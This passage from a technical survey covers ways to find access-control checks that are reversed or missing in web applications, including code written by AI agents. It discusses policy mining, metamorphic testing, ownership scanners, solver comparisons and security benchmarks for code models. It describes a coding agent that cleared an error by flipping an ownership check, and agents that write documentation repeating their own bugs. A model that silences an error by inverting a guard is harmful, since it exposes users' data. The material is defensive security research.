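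For the small rule, the ownership and administrator patterns together give "administrator or owner". If the code reverses the ownership test, its condition becomes "administrator or not the owner", and the solver can produce an example in which a member opens somebody else's record. It would do this for each of the 97 reversed handlers, because it compares each one with the catalogue rather than with the other handlers.

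Space checks whether the catalogue allows everything the code permits, but not whether the code permits everything it should. In the education app, it could therefore report that strangers have access, but not that teachers are denied it.

Near and Jackson examined the 50 most-watched open-source Rails applications on GitHub, 30 of which had some access control. Their tool, Space, found 23 bugs in eight of them and raised ten false alarms. Ten of the bugs were failures to require a login, and five broke ownership rules. In MediumClone, a blogging platform, even a visitor with no account could update any post. The developer had forgotten throughout the application to restrict users to changing their own posts, so comparing one part of the code with another would not have revealed the bug.

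Someone had to spend about 15 to 25 minutes per application mapping its record types onto the catalogue. Many of the applications, though, were examples or abandoned projects. Because the catalogue contains only normal policies, Space also misses violations of unusual ones. If a shop wants to hide customers' card numbers even from administrators, Space will accept code that shows administrators the numbers. The false alarms came from applications that deliberately treated one field differently from the rest of the record. One photo site, for instance, let users leave feedback on other people's photos but not change anything else.

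### Ownership in the database

Database tables offer another clue to P. If each row in a posts table holds a user's ID, somebody decided that posts belong to users. In *Detecting Broken Object-Level Authorization Vulnerabilities in Database-Backed Applications*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied 101 known vulnerabilities and found four kinds of rule that applications had failed to enforce.

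| Rule depends on | Example | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Users may close only their own posts | 63 |
| Membership | Managers may rename only forums they belong to | 7 |
| Hierarchy | Managers may delete notices only in forums they belong to | 9 |
| Status | Nobody may comment on a closed post | 22 |

The first three rules follow from links between tables, such as a column in one table that holds keys from another. The status rule depends on a column that records the state of a related object. Developers often use links without declaring them in the database, so the researchers' tool, BolaRay, also infers them from the program's queries. It then checks whether the code enforces the matching rule before each operation. In 25 popular applications, it found 193 real vulnerabilities, 178 of them new, and raised 54 false alarms. Maintainers have confirmed 155 of the new vulnerabilities.

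This evidence would help with the invoice page even if a model omitted the ownership check from every handler, because the customer column in the invoice table would still suggest that one belongs there. A reversed check is harder to detect. All 101 vulnerabilities in the study came from missing or incomplete checks, and BolaRay looks for missing checks, so it might pass a handler that compares the right two columns but grants access when they differ.

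Table structure also leaves part of the policy unspecified. An author column could belong to a private diary or a public blog, so it doesn't show who may read a post. Some tables have no column that identifies a user. *Ensuring Authorized Updates in Multi-user Database-Backed Applications* (Eykholt, Prakash and Mozafari) reports that, in ten popular open-source web applications, an average of 21% of tables had to be combined with others to match rows to users.

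### Existing permissions and access logs

Organisations that have run a system for years often have a large table of who can open what, but no record of why. Role mining searches such a table for groups of people with the same permissions. If ten accountants can all open the same 30 folders, it groups those 30 permissions into a candidate "accountant" role. Attribute-based mining looks for conditions based on facts about people and objects, such as "the caller works in the finance department". Relationship-based mining looks for links between them, such as "the caller manages the project that owns this document". In each case the goal is a short set of rules that reproduces the existing permissions, perhaps with a few exceptions for somebody to investigate.

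Such a miner reproduces systematic errors along with everything else. It would recover "administrator or not the owner" from the permissions that a reversed ownership test creates, which accurately summarizes I. The summary may still be valuable, because most people would question that one-line rule immediately, while hardly anybody would notice the pattern by reading the full table, which has a million entries for 1,000 members with one record each.

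Shen describes a system called Bazz that uses one table of users' access to resources and another of their group memberships. It assumes that members of a group should have the same access and that outsiders should not have it. If a member lacks access that the others have, there may be a fail-closed fault, and if an outsider has that access, there may be a fail-open one. Bazz prioritizes cases where only a small part of a group differs from the rest, again assuming that the majority is right.

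Access logs support a similar method, which Bauer and others used to find people whom a system wrongly refuses. It learns rules of the form "whoever uses S also uses T" and scores each with two measures:

```
support    = records with both S and T / all records
confidence = records with both S and T / records with S
```

Suppose 40 of 200 employees have opened the laboratory door, and 38 of those 40 have also opened the storeroom. The support is 38/200, or 19%, and the confidence is 38/40, or 95%. The miner predicts that the other two will also need the storeroom, and an administrator can grant them access before they are locked out.

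As Shen notes, this method misses people with too much access. Users have little reason to report such access, because the system works normally for them. Capital One took four months after the original misconfiguration to discover a breach that affected more than 100 million people. Until someone identifies the fault, the log records each improper visit as a success, and a miner that learns from successes will treat the visit as normal.

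### Written rules and back-translation

Documents can state P directly, and language models have made it much easier to extract rules from them. Habib and colleagues published a template-based system for this in November 2026. Each template records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource, and under what condition. A formal grammar restricts the model's output to valid templates. Without it, 32 of 714 outputs were too malformed to use. A program then compiles the templates into a policy and labels each rule with the identifier of its source sentence.

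Correct form does not guarantee correct meaning, so Habib and colleagues added a check that works backwards from the rule:

1. Five simple tests look for signs of a misreading, such as a sentence with "may" or "must" that produced no permission or duty.
2. A fixed template turns each extracted rule back into an English sentence.
3. A model compares that sentence with the original, using the two preceding sentences to work out words such as "he".
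4. If they differ, or if one of the simple tests fails, a person reviews the rule.

Suppose the requirement is "nurses may not change prescriptions". If the extracted rule is a permission, step 2 produces "nurses may change prescriptions", which plainly contradicts the requirement. Using a fixed template to write this sentence helps, because a model asked to describe the rule might write a more plausible rule instead of the extracted one, which would hide the error.

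To measure this, Habib and colleagues planted 650 errors in existing policies. The comparison in step 3 caught 94.6% of them, including all 120 in which they had turned a permission into a prohibition or the reverse. It also caught 90.8% of permissions that covered a broader resource than the sentence did, a fault that the structural verifier in their earlier system, Text2NGAC, had mostly missed. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of correct permissions.

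The perfect score for reversals is encouraging, but most of the 120 cases were probably permissions that became prohibitions, because the Text2NGAC policies used have few prohibitions. The same comparison should also expose prohibitions that became permissions.

On the system's real output, the check flagged 75 of the 714 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with serious errors. None of the 31 was a reversal. The most common error, in 18 sentences, was recording a permission or duty as a statement that one thing contains another. In three of the five sentences the check missed, the rule had lost a condition. A rule that has lost "until registration closes" still closely resembles its source, whereas a reversed rule means the opposite. A judge model from another family found 24 of the 31 errors, and the two judges together missed four.

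A correctly extracted condition can also be lost when the policy is exported. The software that enforces these policies cannot evaluate conditions, so the ordinary export grants conditional permissions whether or not their conditions are met. This made 98 of 715 permissions broader than the text allowed. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export, which withholds those permissions and leaves the application to check the conditions.

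Back-translation would therefore expose a reversed rule if someone had written down the right one to compare it with. The education app had no published statement of its intended rule. A tool could still have translated the app's guard into English as "refuse callers who have signed in; let everyone else continue", but the app's owner would then have had to state the intended rule.

### Evidence from outside the code

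Mining P from code alone is difficult because the same program can be right under one policy and wrong under another. Two organisations could run identical programs even though one wants members to open only their own records and the other runs a peer-review exercise in which members may open everyone's records except their own. A miner that reads only the program must return the same rule for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them. More code or a better model would not change this. When the code is the only record of the policy, mining can reveal disagreements between parts of the code, but not a mistake that every part shares.

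Code usually contains some traces of what its authors intended. Engler and colleagues call function names and similar conventions "latent specifications". If a function called `ownerOnly` admits everybody except the owner, its name is evidence that its logic is backwards. Any other evidence has to come from outside the guards.

| Evidence | What it could show about a reversed ownership test | Where it falls short |
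|---|---|---|
| Documents | A sentence says that members may open their own records | Nobody wrote the rule down, or it is out of date |
| Database structure | Each record has an owner | It does not settle what owners or strangers may do |
| User interface | A "My records" page links to records that the server then refuses to show | It reveals little about requests that no page offers |
| Human answers | The system's owner says that strangers must not get in | Somebody has to ask about the right case |

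The interface is good evidence for permissions, because developers have little reason to offer a button that never works. It is weaker evidence for prohibitions. In MediumClone, one page correctly stopped users from opening the form to edit another person's profile, but the server accepted the update from anyone who sent it directly. Near and Jackson found that developers often assume people will use only the pages provided. Most of the bugs that Space found required a hand-made request to exploit.

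These sources are useful only to the extent that they are independent of the guard. If a coding agent reverses a check and then writes the documentation from its own code, the documentation will probably repeat the mistake, and a back-translation check will find no mismatch. If the agent also designed the tables and pages, one misunderstanding could affect them all. A sentence the user wrote before the agent began is therefore better evidence of the intended policy than a polished manual the agent wrote afterwards.

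Human answers can suffer from the same dependence if the questions come from the code. An earlier tool, *Derailer* (Near and Jackson, 2014), listed the ways an application could expose its data and asked the user which of the conditions on those exposures mattered for security. The answers became a specification, and the tool highlighted exposures that lacked one of the chosen conditions. This works when a check is missing from only some places, but it helps much less when the developer forgot the rule everywhere, because the condition never appears in a question. Near and Jackson later gave MediumClone's unprotected posts as an example of a bug that Derailer would struggle to find.

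Asking about requests instead of conditions avoids that gap. The question "Should one member be able to open another member's record?" makes sense whether the code checks ownership correctly, backwards or not at all. For the small rule, P is determined for every signed-in caller by four such questions, one for each combination of whether the caller is an administrator and whether the caller is the owner.

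## Checks that compare callers, runs or policies

Four questions are enough to check the small rule, but an application with dozens of functions and several kinds of caller could need thousands. A tester can avoid most of them by comparing the application's answers with each other instead of with a list of correct answers. For example, if an exam app allows a stranger's request but refuses a teacher's, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing exactly what teachers may do.

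### Signing in should not reduce access

Metamorphic testing turns this kind of expectation into a test. A metamorphic relation states how the results of two or more runs must relate when their inputs differ in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (Bayati Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. Confirming that a path is the shortest could mean examining every other path. But the shortest path from a to b must be as long as the shortest path from b to a, so if the two runs give different lengths, the program is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the correct length.

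For access control, let q be a request and q+ the same request from a caller with one more privilege. A useful relation is:

```
if I(q) = permit, then I(q+) = permit
```

A tester can apply this relation to the Lovable education app by treating "signed in" as the extra privilege. The tester calls the function that returns user records, once without an account and once as a teacher. The anonymous call returns the records and the teacher's call returns "Access denied", so the relation fails.

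The tester didn't need to write down the right answer to either call. If the intended policy P obeys the relation, at least one of the answers must be wrong, though the failure doesn't show which. If P permits the anonymous call, it also permits the teacher's, so the refusal is a mistake. If P denies the anonymous call, the success is a mistake. The argument works even for account deletion, where P probably refuses both strangers and ordinary students. For that function the tester would have to restore the data between the two runs, since the second call might otherwise fail only because the first had deleted the account.

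Some policies break the relation on purpose. A sign-up page may turn away people who already have an account. The rule against nurses changing prescriptions removes access from a clinical employee who gains the nurse role, and a rule against approving one's own expenses removes access from the person who filed them. Someone therefore has to decide which privileges should only add access, and for which functions.

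### A catalogue for web systems

Mai, Pastore and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Security Testing for Web Systems*, wrote 22 relations that apply to any web system. One of them is that a user should not be able to open a page directly if the interface never offers it to that user. The tool checks this in four steps:

1. A crawler signs in as each test user, follows the links and forms, and records the addresses it finds.
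2. The tool picks an action from one user's session whose address the crawler never found for a second user. It skips the pair if the second user supervises the first.
3. It repeats the session with the second user's credentials.
4. It reports a vulnerability if both users get the same page.

This check uses the missing link in place of a stated prohibition, although an interface is weaker evidence of what P forbids than of what it permits.

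Mai and colleagues found 10 of 12 known vulnerabilities in a commercial system and in Jenkins, a tool that automatically builds and tests software. Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues later expanded the catalogue to 76 relations and used it to find 12 of 14 vulnerabilities in Jenkins and Joomla, a content management system. Several came from missing permission checks, such as one that let Jenkins users with read-only access cancel other people's queued jobs.

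That detection rate is somewhat inflated because the tool itself had discovered four of the 14 vulnerabilities, so eight of ten is a fairer figure. Those ten came from a set of 36 known vulnerabilities, and the catalogue's relations addressed only 13 of the 36. One of the two missed vulnerabilities required changing the server's configuration during the test. The other involved cancelling a restart, which the researchers could not reproduce on a lightly loaded server.

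The crawler could not reach everything. Without five short scripts that the researchers wrote by hand, the tool found nine of the 14. Gaps in the crawl also caused most of the false alarms, because the tool treated a page as hidden from a user when the crawler had failed to find the link. False alarms were still rare, arising from 121 of 93,359 generated inputs in one set-up and 103 of 55,174 in the other.

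Another relation in the catalogue tests object-level authorization. The tool takes one user's request and replaces an identifier in it with one from another user's request. The response must be an error or something the first user already saw during the crawl.

The table applies both relations, and two about privileges, to the four mistakes in the small rule. For the hidden page, the first user is assumed to own the record and the second to be another member.

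| Relation | Whole rule reversed | Ownership test reversed | No check | Any signed-in caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming an administrator never removes access | found | missed | missed | missed |
| Becoming the owner never removes access | found | found | missed | missed |
| A hidden page does not open by direct address | missed | missed | found | found |
| Another user's identifier reveals nothing new | found | found | found | found |

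The privilege relations are good at finding reversed checks, but they can't detect excessive access. They miss the two right-hand columns because a guard that gives everyone the same excessive access never takes access away.

The hidden-page relation has the opposite weakness. The tool draws no conclusion when the first user's request ends in an error, because it then has no way to determine what the second user should see. A reversed guard refuses the owner, so the tool reports nothing. The relation would also miss the education app's guard, which gives every signed-in user an error. If an administrator were the first user, the relation would catch the reversed ownership test, but it would still miss a reversal of the whole rule, which refuses administrators too.

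The check in the last row catches all four mistakes, but only if the crawler found a request with an identifier to replace. It also assumes the crawl showed each user everything they are allowed to see. If members are allowed to read each other's records by a route the crawler never took, the tool will raise a false alarm.

The tools in these two studies ran the system under test. *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026) applies relations to code written by language models without running it. A judge reads the code and reasons about whether a relation would hold, for instance after an attacker adds a malicious fragment to an input. This works on snippets that are too incomplete to run. It has an important drawback for detecting reversed guards, because a judge can misread a condition, whereas two real calls to the education app would show the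 contradiction regardless of how anyone interpreted the code.

### The same request under several identities

Object-level faults are hard to detect from a single account because a member's request doesn't show that the record belongs to someone else. A scanner with two accounts can fetch a record from the owner's account and then try to fetch it from the other.

*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that automates this. A flaw in McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform, motivated the work. In 2025 two researchers logged in to a forgotten McHire test account with 123456 as both username and password. They could then read any applicant's chat transcript and contact details by lowering a number in a request. The flaw exposed up to about 64 million records, though the vendor disputes the scale.

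AuthProbe needs the address of a running service, two or more accounts that the tester controls, and an OpenAPI document, which is a machine-readable list of the requests a service accepts. It then works as follows:

1. It looks in the document for pairs of addresses such as `/applications`, which lists records, and `/applications/{id}`, which returns one.
2. It requests the list as each user and treats the records in a user's list as that user's own.
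3. It fetches each record as its owner.
4. It fetches each record again as every other user whose list did not contain it.
5. It reports a leak if the request succeeds and returns an object with the identifier that the scanner asked for.

The identifier test in step 5 prevents a common false alarm, where a service refuses a request but returns a general error message marked as a success. AuthProbe also repeats requests with no credentials, steps through neighbouring record numbers, and checks whether error messages reveal which records exist. It can automatically block a release if it finds a serious fault.

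Barach tested AuthProbe on two small recruitment services written for the purpose. The vulnerable one checked that callers had signed in but not which applications they owned. With two users and three applications each, AuthProbe reported seven serious findings. Six covered every possible case of one user reading the other's application, and the seventh was a successful attempt to reach records by stepping through their numbers. It also gave a medium-severity warning that the numbers were easy to guess. It reported nothing on the repaired service. Scans took between 16 and 114 milliseconds, depending on the number of records.

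The experiment shows little more than that the mechanism works, because Barach wrote the scanner, the fault and the repair. False alarms are likely on real services with more varied policies. For example, a blog might list only a user's own articles but let anyone open any article, and AuthProbe would report each of those public articles as a leak.

Faults in the list cause more trouble because AuthProbe uses the list to determine who owns each record. If the list shows everyone's records to everyone, AuthProbe treats every user as the owner of every record and has no cross-reads to try.

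AuthProbe can also miss part of the fault when an ownership check is reversed. Suppose Alice owns record 1, Bob owns record 2, and the check is backwards only for requests for single records. AuthProbe reports that Alice can open record 2. In step 3 it also receives the service's refusal to show Alice her own record, but its rules contain no finding for that, so it doesn't report the fail-closed half of the fault.

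In many Lovable applications, however, one row-level security policy controls both lists and single records. A reversed policy would then put record 2 in Alice's list and record 1 in Bob's, and AuthProbe would infer that Alice owns record 2 and Bob owns record 1. The service would refuse the cross-reads, and the scanner would report no leak because it checks only whether the lists and the single-record reads are consistent. A tester could prevent this by creating the records through known accounts and giving AuthProbe the true owners.

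The scanner checks only read access, so it would not test the account deletion or bulk email functions in the education app. It also doesn't account for roles, so a tester who added an administrator's account to check the small rule could get false alarms whenever the administrator's list left out records an administrator may open.

A monitor that watches live traffic needs no test accounts. *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents one that records which objects each user has successfully accessed and treats requests for unfamiliar objects as riskier. In a test with scripted traffic, it flagged 998 of 1,000 improper requests and none of 1,000 normal ones. The monitor learns from a successful access only if it matches patterns that someone configured beforehand. If those patterns are loose,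 a reversed access check would let unauthorized users open records, and the monitor would then treat those records as familiar to them.

### Requests that pass through several services

Large applications often consist of many small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. Suppose a customer asks an order service for a receipt, and the order service fetches it from an invoice service. The order service may check the customer correctly, while the invoice service accepts any request from another internal service. A test that sends requests only to the order service would miss the weaker check. Checks that agree at first may also diverge as different teams change them.

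*LLM-Generated Authorization Tests for Microservices*, a University of Arizona licensing notice, describes a framework aimed at this problem. A language model reads the services' documentation, infers who may do what, and generates tests that follow a request through the later services. The university says the framework detects drift more reliably than existing test generators, but the notice gives no detection or false-alarm rates and no description of the systems used for testing. The framework also depends on the documentation, which may repeat a reversed rule if a coding agent wrote it from the code.

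### Asking a solver where two policies differ

All of these methods send requests and check the responses, so they can miss a fault that their requests don't reach. If both policies are available as formulas, a program called a solver can search for any request on which they differ. If it finds none, it has proved that the formulas agree on every request.

The small rule takes only a few lines. As before, A means that the caller is an administrator and O that the caller owns the record:

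```
P = A or O          (intended)
I = A or not O      (ownership test reversed)
```

The comparison needs two queries, one for each direction of error.

```
I and not P    =  (A or not O) and not A and not O  =  not A and not O
P and not I    =  (A or O) and not A and O          =  not A and O
```

In the upper query, `not P` is true only for a caller who is neither an administrator nor the owner. The reversed rule permits that caller because `not O` is true. In the lower query, `not I` is true only for a member who owns the record, and P permits that member.

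| Query | Counterexample | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| I permits, P denies | A = false, O = false: a member opens another's record | fail-open |
| P permits, I denies | A = false, O = true: a member opens their own record | fail-closed |

The two queries describe the fail-open and fail-closed sets exactly. They also catch the overly permissive guards that satisfied both privilege relations. For example, if the code permits every signed-in caller, the upper query still has a solution but the lower one has none.

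The same method exposes the faulty Cedar policy for finance managers, in which an exception for the corporate network also waived the time limit. Let B stand for business hours, V for an approved invoice and N for the corporate network:

```
written    = (B and V) or N
intended   = B and (V or N)

written and not intended  =  N and not B
intended and not written  =  no solution
```

The solver's counterexample is a manager on the corporate network outside business hours. Cedar is well suited to this kind of analysis because it has no loops, so each policy translates directly into a formula. Zhou and colleagues relied on this property for the "ceiling" and "floor" checks in their benchmark, each of which is half of a policy comparison.

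A solver checks only the formula it is given. In the invented example where one owner's ID was the number 17 and the other the text "17", a formula that treated the two as equal would make the guard look correct, although the running program refused every member. Ordinary application code is also much harder to turn into formulas than a Cedar policy, because its guards are scattered among database queries and page logic. *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications* (Zhang, Bali and colleagues, 2026) addresses the preliminary step of extracting a policy from the code.

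### Comparing a policy with its previous version

Often there is no formula for P, but people were content with an earlier version of the policy. Change-impact analysis compares the old version with the new one and lists the requests whose answers changed. Margrave, a tool from 2005, does this for XACML policies. As Shen explains, it turns each policy into a decision diagram, in which a path through yes-or-no questions ends in one of four outcomes. Combining the diagrams of two versions gives 16 possible transitions, including "permit to deny" and "deny to permit". Cirg, the request generator described earlier, relied on Margrave for its comparisons.

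In an earlier example, a coding agent cleared an error by changing `!==` to `===` in the small rule's ownership test. A change-impact report at the level of formulas would contain two lines:

| Caller and record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Member, own record | permit | deny |
| Member, another's record | deny | permit |

Few people who read this would approve the change. But the tool's output doesn't show which version is right. If the agent were fixing a reversed guard, the tool would produce the same two rows with the answers swapped, so a person has to decide whether each difference was intended. The method also doesn't help with a guard that was backwards when the model first wrote it.

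### Summaries of what a policy allows

For a first version, the alternative is to show its effect to someone who knows what it should be. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers built PolicySummarizer, a tool that produces such a description, and report on it in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2026). One of their examples comes from Amazon's cloud storage. A musician wants the public to have certain songs and lyrics and nothing else, and writes a policy that amounts to this:

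```
Allow  everyone  to read  everything
Deny   everyone  to read  whatever is NOT in
       mp3s/A1/*.mp3, lyrics/A1/*.txt
```

A denial overrides a permission, so the two rules together leave only the listed files open. The policy is correct, but readers have to work through a double negative to see that. It would also be easy to get backwards, because the second rule uses the word `NotResource` in Amazon's language. If the musician wrote `Resource` instead, the policy would hide the listed files and publish everything else.

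PolicySummarizer turns the policy into a formula and then into an automaton, a diagram that accepts exactly the file names the policy allows. From that it derives a pattern for those names, which in this example runs to more than 4,000 characters. A language model shortens it:

```
(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)
```

The tool scores the model's version against the long pattern by dividing the number of names that match both by the number that match at least one. A score of 1 means that the patterns agree on every name up to a set length. If the score falls below a threshold the user chooses, the tool returns the long pattern instead.

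The mean score on 746 policies from Amazon, Microsoft and Google was 0.93, but individual results were nearly all or nothing. For Amazon, 497 of 546 summaries matched the policy exactly and 27 had almost nothing in common with it. The researchers therefore recommend a threshold of 1 for important reviews.

The check matters because models can describe a policy fluently without working out its effects. Vatsa and colleagues asked several models, mostly from 2025, whether Amazon policies would allow particular requests. The best reasoning model, Grok 3, was right 67.9% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since half of the requests should have been allowed.

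The tool can also use the two queries above to summarise how two policies differ. In 546 pairs of an original policy and an altered copy, 302 copies allowed more requests, 48 allowed fewer, 126 were equivalent, and 44 allowed some requests that the original refused but refused some that it allowed. The solver ran out of time on the other 26. A copy with a reversed ownership test would belong with the 44, because it lets members open other people's records but not their own. Changes in both directions are therefore a useful warning sign of a reversal, although a legitimate reorganisation of roles can also cause them.

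In a study with 41 software engineers and graduate students, the summaries made policies much easier to review.

| Task | Correct with the policy's code | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything a policy allows | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| List the paths a change added | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| List the paths a change removed | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

Everyone saw the code first and the summary afterwards, so practice may account for part of the gain. The two policies in the change task were equivalent, and the right answer to both questions was "none". The result shows that summaries stop people from imagining changes, but not that they help people notice a reversed rule.

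PolicySummarizer also describes which resources a policy opens, but not who may open them. That is enough for the musician, but it would hide the fault in the education app, because the summary would be "all user records" whether the guard admits teachers or strangers. The underlying formula includes the caller, so the summary could be extended to show it.

### Proving that code matches the wrong policy

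Passing tests show that the code is right for the requests they cover. A proof that code and policy agree covers every request in the model, so it is much stronger evidence that I equals the written policy, but it is no evidence that the written policy equals P. If someone had documented the education app's rule as "refuse callers whose role is `authenticated`", a solver would have proved the guard correct.

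Vatsa and colleagues cite real cases of this kind at Dow Jones and Verizon, where customer data was exposed because the cloud systems followed their settings, but the settings were not what the administrators believed they had written. They see a resulting dilemma for policies that models write. If an administrator can specify the policy completely and unambiguously, they argue, ordinary software can compile it and the model is unnecessary. If the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing definite to check the model's policy against.

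The dilemma is less strict than it looks. People who cannot write a complete policy can often recognise a wrong one, and PolicySummarizer relies on that ability. They can also state part of a policy with confidence. Shen lists the need for someone to write formal properties as a main drawback of verification, along with the cost of updating them whenever the policy changes, but a property can be much shorter than a policy. Here are two for the small rule:

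```
floor:     if O, then permit
ceiling:   if not A and not O, then deny
```

The floor, "owners may open their own records", is enough to expose both a reversed ownership test and a reversal of the whole rule, because the solver would return a member who is denied access to their own record. Code with no check satisfies the floor, and so does code that admits any signed-in caller. Catching those errors requires the ceiling, and whoever writes it must have considered a member requesting someone else's record.

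## What current evaluations of code models measure

Floors and ceilings could show how often models write wrong guards, and in which direction, if researchers applied them to enough generated code. The usual way to measure a code model is a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with hidden tests that decide whether each answer passes. How much a benchmark reveals about backwards guards depends on four things:

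- whether any of its tasks involve access control;
- whether a task states the intended policy or leaves the model to guess it;
- whether the hidden tests include both an entitled caller who must succeed and an unentitled caller whom the code must refuse;
- whether the results separate inversions from missing checks.

### Tests of function and tests of security

The best-known benchmarks test only whether code works. In HumanEval and MBPP, a model writes single functions, and in SWE-bench, an agent fixes reported problems in real projects. Top scores are now so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish good models from better ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped using that benchmark in February, saying it was increasingly contaminated (its tasks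 had appeared in training data). These benchmarks don't require any test that the code denies someone access, so an access check that lets everyone in can get full marks.

Security benchmarks add tests that attack the code. Some early ones measured security on one set of tasks and function on another, which rewarded models for avoiding risky work. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a small model that other researchers had trained to write safer code. On separate tasks, the training had seemed to improve security without harming function. When both kinds of test were run on the same programs, the share that were both working and secure was 13.8% before the training and 7.4% after it. This share, called the joint pass rate, suits access control because a guard that refuses everybody doesn't count as a pass.

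Joint scoring of security and function can catch code that is too strict, as a task from Peng's benchmark shows. The function has to store a visitor's language preference in a web header without letting an attacker insert extra lines. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, gave a small Qwen model relevant security advice for the task. In four of five attempts, the model's code blocked the attack but also rejected a valid list of languages, so it passed the security test and failed the functional one.

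Five other benchmarks also test the security of generated code:

- *SeCodePLT* (2024) has about 5,900 samples in Python, C, C++ and Java, covering 44 kinds of weakness.
- BaxBench, which Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) introduced in *BaxBench*, asks for 28 small web back ends in each of 14 programming frameworks. Experts wrote attacks to run against the finished servers.
- SusVibes, from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, has 186 feature requests for real Python projects. Human programmers had once built each feature with a vulnerability and later repaired it.
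- Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A.S.E*, present a benchmark with 120 tasks set in whole repositories.
- LSCBench, from Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, has 450 tasks in seven languages.

The table compares them on the four points. A question mark means that the answer is not established.

| Benchmark | Access-control tasks | Intended policy | Entitled and unentitled callers | Inversions counted separately |
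|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional suites | only by chance | varies | not required | no |
| CWEval | ? | left out | both kinds of test, callers ? | no |
| *SeCodePLT* | yes | left out, with an optional reminder | both kinds of test, callers ? | no |
| BaxBench | ? | ? | both kinds of test, callers ? | no |
| SusVibes | ? | left out | both kinds of test, callers ? | no |
| A.S.E | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| LSCBench | 24 of 150 scenarios | left out | probably both | no |

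Designers who leave the access policy out of a task do so deliberately, to imitate users who ask for a feature and never mention security. This makes the task realistic, but a model that writes a wrong guard may have guessed a different policy rather than written a known one backwards.

*SeCodePLT* includes tasks for both missing authorization (CWE-862) and incorrect authorization (CWE-863). One task is to write a function that manages users' permissions in an application. The optional reminder for such a task stresses the importance of access control but does not necessarily specify who may do what. In a manually run test of 153 Python examples, the coding tool Cursor wrote no secure code for CWE-863 in some settings. The examples cover many kinds of weakness, so this result is probably based on only a handful of tasks.

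The verdicts are not always reliable either. For some weaknesses, a language model, rather than a test, judges the code. In one published example, Cursor wrote a function that deletes a file without first checking whether it exists. The judge called the function insecure because another process could interfere between the check and the deletion, although the function contains no check. A judge that makes this mistake could also misread whether a condition grants or denies access.

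An executable test that checks whether the code calls a particular protective function would pass a reversed guard, which still calls that function. Wu and colleagues found this kind of check when they inspected a public SusVibes test. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all their security tests by hand and rewrote those tied to one way of solving the problem, which should reduce the risk.

Much of the working code that models write on these benchmarks is still insecure. The best set-up in Zhao's experiments, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the SusVibes tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. On the remaining 45% of tasks, where its code worked, the code was vulnerable. When Kadam ran newer models on the same benchmark in 2026, leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten. On BaxBench, Vero and colleagues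 successfully attacked around half of the working programs.

### How LSCBench tests a vulnerability

LSCBench has the most useful results on access control because its designers report them by type of weakness. Of its 150 scenarios, 115 come from publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Five security experts made the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. For each scenario, Wu and colleagues deleted the vulnerable part of a project and had an agent rewrite it from a description. They did this at three scales, for a total of 450 tasks, deleting only the affected functions, the whole files containing them, or a larger part of the source code, usually up to 8,000 lines.

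A separate agent drafted the descriptions without seeing the developers' fix. A second agent, running on the same model but able to see the fix, rewrote them so that every statement was true of both the vulnerable and the repaired code. The five experts then reviewed the result. Requiring statements to be true of both versions keeps hints about the vulnerability out of the task, but it also excludes the access rule. For the invoice page described earlier, the description could say that the page returns the invoice with the requested number, but not that only the invoice's owner may see it, because that is false of the vulnerable version.

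The researchers found that many of the existing tests for the catalogued vulnerabilities were unfit for grading. Some searched the source code for words from the repair, so a program could pass by containing the right comment. The experts, working with an agent, wrote new tests that attack the running program from outside and observe what happens. Every scenario had to produce these results before the researchers accepted it:

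| Version of the code | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable original | pass | fail |
| Repaired | pass | pass |
| Vulnerable original with the repair pasted in as comments | (no requirement) | fail |
| Nothing written | fail | fail |

A server that never starts lets nobody in, so a careless test would count it as secure. The bottom row guards against this mistake. Eight tasks had this problem, and the researchers removed those tasks' scenarios.

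The requirement in the top row, that the vulnerable version must work, unintentionally excludes complete inversions. If someone proposed the Lovable education app as a scenario, the researchers would have to discard it. Its reversed guard gives every signed-in teacher an error, so the vulnerable original would fail any functional test in which a teacher calls a guarded function. CWEval, SeCodePLT and SusVibes have the same requirement, so their tasks come from faults that admit unauthorized users without blocking the callers in the functional tests. A model can still write a complete inversion when it attempts one of these tasks, but none of the tasks was built from one.

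### What the six agents achieved

Wu and colleagues gave all 450 tasks to six models working as coding agents, with one attempt at each task and no internet access. They later reran four of the models with one sentence added to every task, asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Joint pass rate with the reminder |
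|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not tested |

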